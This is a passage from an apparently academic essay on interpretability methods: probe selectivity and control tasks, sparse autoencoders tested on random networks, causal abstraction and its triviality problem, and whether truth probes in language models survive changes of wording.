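The three probes identified parts of speech almost equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned nonsense nearly as well. Considering selectivity can also change which part of a network seems to represent something. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes might do better on the first layer only because a word's identity is easier to read from it.

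Other researchers accept the need for a comparison but criticise this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble real language, because it always gives a word like "love" the same label, even though "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method reached 74% accuracy on random labels. By that measure it was the least selective method tested, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions whether a probe's success with random labels must be due entirely to the probe.

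A control is more useful when it tests for a specific shortcut the probe might be taking. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched into the model. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, so they must have been detecting something besides position. The margin averaged 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

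A probe for ripeness could be highly selective while reading only colour, because the random labels test for memorisation and not for correlated properties. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the probed property.

### Features in untrained networks

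Researchers can also run the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that redescribes a layer's activity as a combination of a few items from a long list. Researchers hope that each item, called a feature, corresponds to one thing the original network represents. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require researchers to choose a property in advance.

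The list may contain tens of thousands of features, so researchers often have a language model describe them. The model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description. To score the description, researchers show it to a language model along with passages in which certain tokens are marked, and ask whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised parameters. In many settings, descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Scores fell to around chance when the researchers fed random noise into a trained network in place of its usual word vectors.

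A random network can pass on information about which token it has received, so "the word *bridge*" could accurately describe a feature that is active only for that token. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. The usual scores don't capture this difference. It matters a great deal for representation, because a state that responds to many tokens might link several cues to one condition, whereas one that responds to a single token looks like a receptor.

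The comparison with a random network also gives us a rough test for stabilisation. If a feature is already present before training, training can't explain why it is there. Training might still explain why later layers respond to the feature as they do, so the test doesn't show that the feature has no function in the trained network, only that a good description of the feature isn't evidence that it has one.

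In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language models and randomised parts of the autoencoders instead. They held either the directions that define the features or the input patterns that activate them at or near random values. These autoencoders scored almost as high as normal ones for how well descriptions fitted the features (0.87 against 0.90) and how well single features matched known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They did about as well as normal ones at making targeted changes to the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

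Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three of the four designs they tested accounted for 71% of the variation in the more realistic version of this data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. So even when changing a feature has the intended effect on the output, the feature may not be a unit that the network uses.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

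On Shea's account, internal states have content partly because they carry out an algorithm. Researchers can use causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They make changes inside the network and check whether these have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues explain this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of items, such as a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. The correct answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does, and no otherwise. One algorithm for the task has three steps:

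1. Check whether the shapes match.
2. Check whether the faces match.
3. Answer yes if the two checks had the same result.

Suppose a network receives two matching shapes and two different faces, and correctly answers no. The researcher replaces the activations thought to hold the result of the second check with activations from a run in which the faces matched. In the algorithm, changing that result would change the answer to yes, so the swap works if the network's answer changes to yes too. The share of swaps that work is the interchange-intervention accuracy. If it is high, we have some reason to say that those activations represent whether the faces match, because they carry this information, the network uses it, and a swap can make them wrong.

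In an earlier experiment, Geiger and other colleagues found this algorithm in a trained network by rotating the space of possible activations, which means describing the same activity using fixed mixtures of neurons. They did not find it in any set of individual neurons. Rotation is reasonable because networks often spread information across many neurons. But if we allow rotations, we have to decide which other redescriptions to allow.

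A small circuit shows how redescribing a network can lead to over-attribution. One part of the circuit checks whether the shapes match, and another computes the final answer directly from all four items. Nothing separately checks the faces, but we can work out whether they match from these two results. For example, if the shapes match and the answer is yes, the faces must match too. So we can combine the two results to define a "faces match" state, and the circuit then fits the three-step algorithm. To change this supposed state, though, we would have to rewire how the circuit computes its answer.

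Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we may redescribe a network's activity in arbitrarily complicated ways, then under fairly weak assumptions any network fits any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations at each layer, and that every possible output can be reached from some pattern of activations at that layer. Roughly, the redescription can then compute what the algorithm would output after any change to its steps, and set the activations to produce that output.

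They also tested this in practice, with a task in which a language model completes sentences like "When Ann and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the bag to". With sufficiently flexible redescriptions, randomly initialised language models reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy for an algorithm that solves the task, although the models themselves couldn't solve it. Flexible redescriptions also hid real differences between layers. In the task with two pairs, earlier work using simple redescriptions had found that the first layer fitted the algorithm better than later layers did, but this pattern disappeared with flexible redescriptions.

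Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with probes. A flexible enough tool can itself compute what we then credit to the network. One remedy is to allow only linear redescriptions, such as rotations, but Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some networks don't encode everything linearly. They also see no principled way to balance a redescription's accuracy against its complexity. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that clearly store sequences in a non-linear way, but they knew of no large pre-trained language model that encodes a step of an algorithm this way.

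Geiger and colleagues partly accept the triviality result. If all we want to explain is one fixed set of inputs and outputs, they think even a strange redescription can be informative, because we can use it to control the network. But we usually also want to know what the network will do with new inputs. If a child follows the three-step algorithm and can tell up from down, we would expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, we should conclude that the state we found represents sameness only for faces, or not at all. In a 2025 study, Huang and colleagues found that steps of an algorithm that researchers had located using linear redescriptions helped to predict how language models would handle new versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

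This seems to me the right answer, and it fits Shea's case for bridging. We have no particular reason to expect a redescription fitted to shapes and faces to work for arrows, unless the network treats arrows in the same way. But the answer makes attributions depend on how far they generalise, so a researcher who has tested only one kind of input should claim only a narrow content. The amount of training also matters. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, simpler redescriptions were enough to fit the algorithm as training progressed. The fact that some redescription fits is therefore weak evidence, and a simple one that fits the trained network but not the untrained one is much better evidence.

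### Do probes for truth survive a change of wording?

Several groups have trained probes that distinguish true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. If a model really represents truth, the relevant state should stay connected with truth when the wording changes.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this with ten models from four families and more than 2,000 probes. They altered statements from four collections by adding typing errors, negating them, rearranging their word order or translating them into French and Spanish. Negating a statement reverses whether it is true, so they reversed its label too. They measured how improbable each version was under the model, as a guide to how unlike the model's training data it was. They then checked how well three methods could separate true statements from false ones: a linear probe,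 a nonlinear probe, and asking the model whether the statement was true.

Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods scored at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original wording, but the scores fell as the text became less familiar. The standardised slopes, where zero means no decline, were −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the other probe and −0.64 for asking the model. Scores fell on all four collections and for every family of models, and also for exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their usual form.

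Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge depends on a superficial resemblance to their training data. But some of the decline may have occurred because statements had too many typing errors to be readable or were mistranslated by machine. A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is missing, because a different probe might have found it. But the scores fell even more steeply when the researchers asked the model directly, which suggests that the probes weren't the only problem. The models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may do better.

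The study is also limited as a way to find a bridging state, because Haller and colleagues trained a new set of probes for each version of the statements. Their results can show whether the activations separate true from false in French, for example, but not whether the same state does so in both French and English. To show that, a probe trained on English statements would have to work on French ones without further training.

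Yetman describes an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann that tested whether probes transfer to a new kind of statement. Their probes classified between 72% and 97% of ordinary statements correctly, depending on the topic. On negated versions of the same statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. A probe that simply no longer detected truth would score about 50%, so one that scores lower must be detecting a feature that correlates with falsehood in the negated statements.

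A state that tracks which words belong together would respond in the same way to "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is not in Norway", because the two names belong together in both sentences, although only the first is true. To track truth, a state would have to depend on "not" as well, so that the same pair of names counts for truth in one sentence and against it in the other. This resembles size constancy, where the size an image indicates depends on how far away the object is.

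### A state for truth, condition by condition

Suppose a researcher suspects that a state in a language model represents whether a statement is true. The state clearly meets the correlation requirement, at least for familiar wording, where the probes in Haller and colleagues' study did very well. But it also has to correlate with truth among statements that are equally familiar and whose words go together equally well. Common misconceptions and negated sentences are useful test cases because they separate truth from what people often write.

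To test whether the model uses the state, a researcher could alter it so that probes can no longer read truth from it, and then ask the model whether various statements are true. If the model uses the state, its answers should become less certain, while its grammar and ability to name the topic should stay the same. Haller and colleagues found that probe scores and the models' own answers got worse together, but they didn't intervene on the models, so both could have depended on some earlier stage of processing.

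It is harder to establish whether the state links several cues. Typing errors, changes in word order and translations only vary the wording of one claim, so they don't add a cue. A stronger test would have the model judge a statement from different kinds of evidence, for example a statement about a company from its accounts, a witness's report or a program's output. If altering one state affected the model's judgement in all three cases, we would have good reason to think that the state links these cues. If each case depended on a different state, the model might judge truth well without any single state that represents it.

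The researcher can test whether training gave the state its role by examining copies of the model saved at different points in training. If it did, the state should be absent or unused in the untrained copy, and altering it should begin to affect answers as the model learns. The kind of training also matters, because pre-training favours matching what people write, whether or not it is true. The case that the state represents truth is stronger if its effect on answers grows when developers reward accuracy on questions whose answers they have checked.

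Finally, the state has to be capable of error. Haller and colleagues labelled statements by whether they are true in the world, so when a probe classifies a false statement as true, the probe may have misread the state or the state itself may have been wrong. If the model also answers "true", and altering the state so that probes read "false" changes the answer to "false", the state was probably misrepresenting the statement as true. If the model already answered "false", the probe more likely misread the state.

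These two studies support a weaker attribution. The models had states that carried information about the truth of familiar statements, but some probes were probably detecting something more superficial, such as whether words belong together. Better probes or newer models could change this conclusion.

### Descriptions written by a language model

Researchers can save a lot of time by having a language model describe each state in ordinary words, as they do with the features of sparse autoencoders. But the language model is given only passages in which a feature is active, so its description summarises a correlation. Readers can easily mistake a description like "statements the model considers false" for an account of what the feature represents, because it is worded as one.

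The describing model also contains far more knowledge than the state it describes. Given twenty passages about bridges, it will write "bridges", even if the feature responds only to the token "bridge". Heap and colleagues' work on random networks shows that automated descriptions can do well even when the network has learned nothing. Some of the knowledge in a fluent description may therefore come from the describing model, just as some of the knowledge a non-linear probe appears to find may come from the probe.

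We can still use such a description as a hypothesis. If the feature represents bridges, it should respond to "viaduct" and to the French word "pont", but not to the card game or the bridge of a nose. In a model that takes images, a response to photographs of bridges would be stronger evidence, because a photograph and a word have little else in common. Researchers should choose these tests after the description is written and include cases that the describing model never saw.

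Passing all of these tests would show only that the feature correlates with bridges across several cues. To show that the network uses the feature, researchers would have to change it and see whether the output changes as it would if the network were mistaken about bridges. For example, if the model were planning a route across a river, weakening the feature should lead it to plan a ferry crossing or a longer way round, not just avoid the word "bridge".
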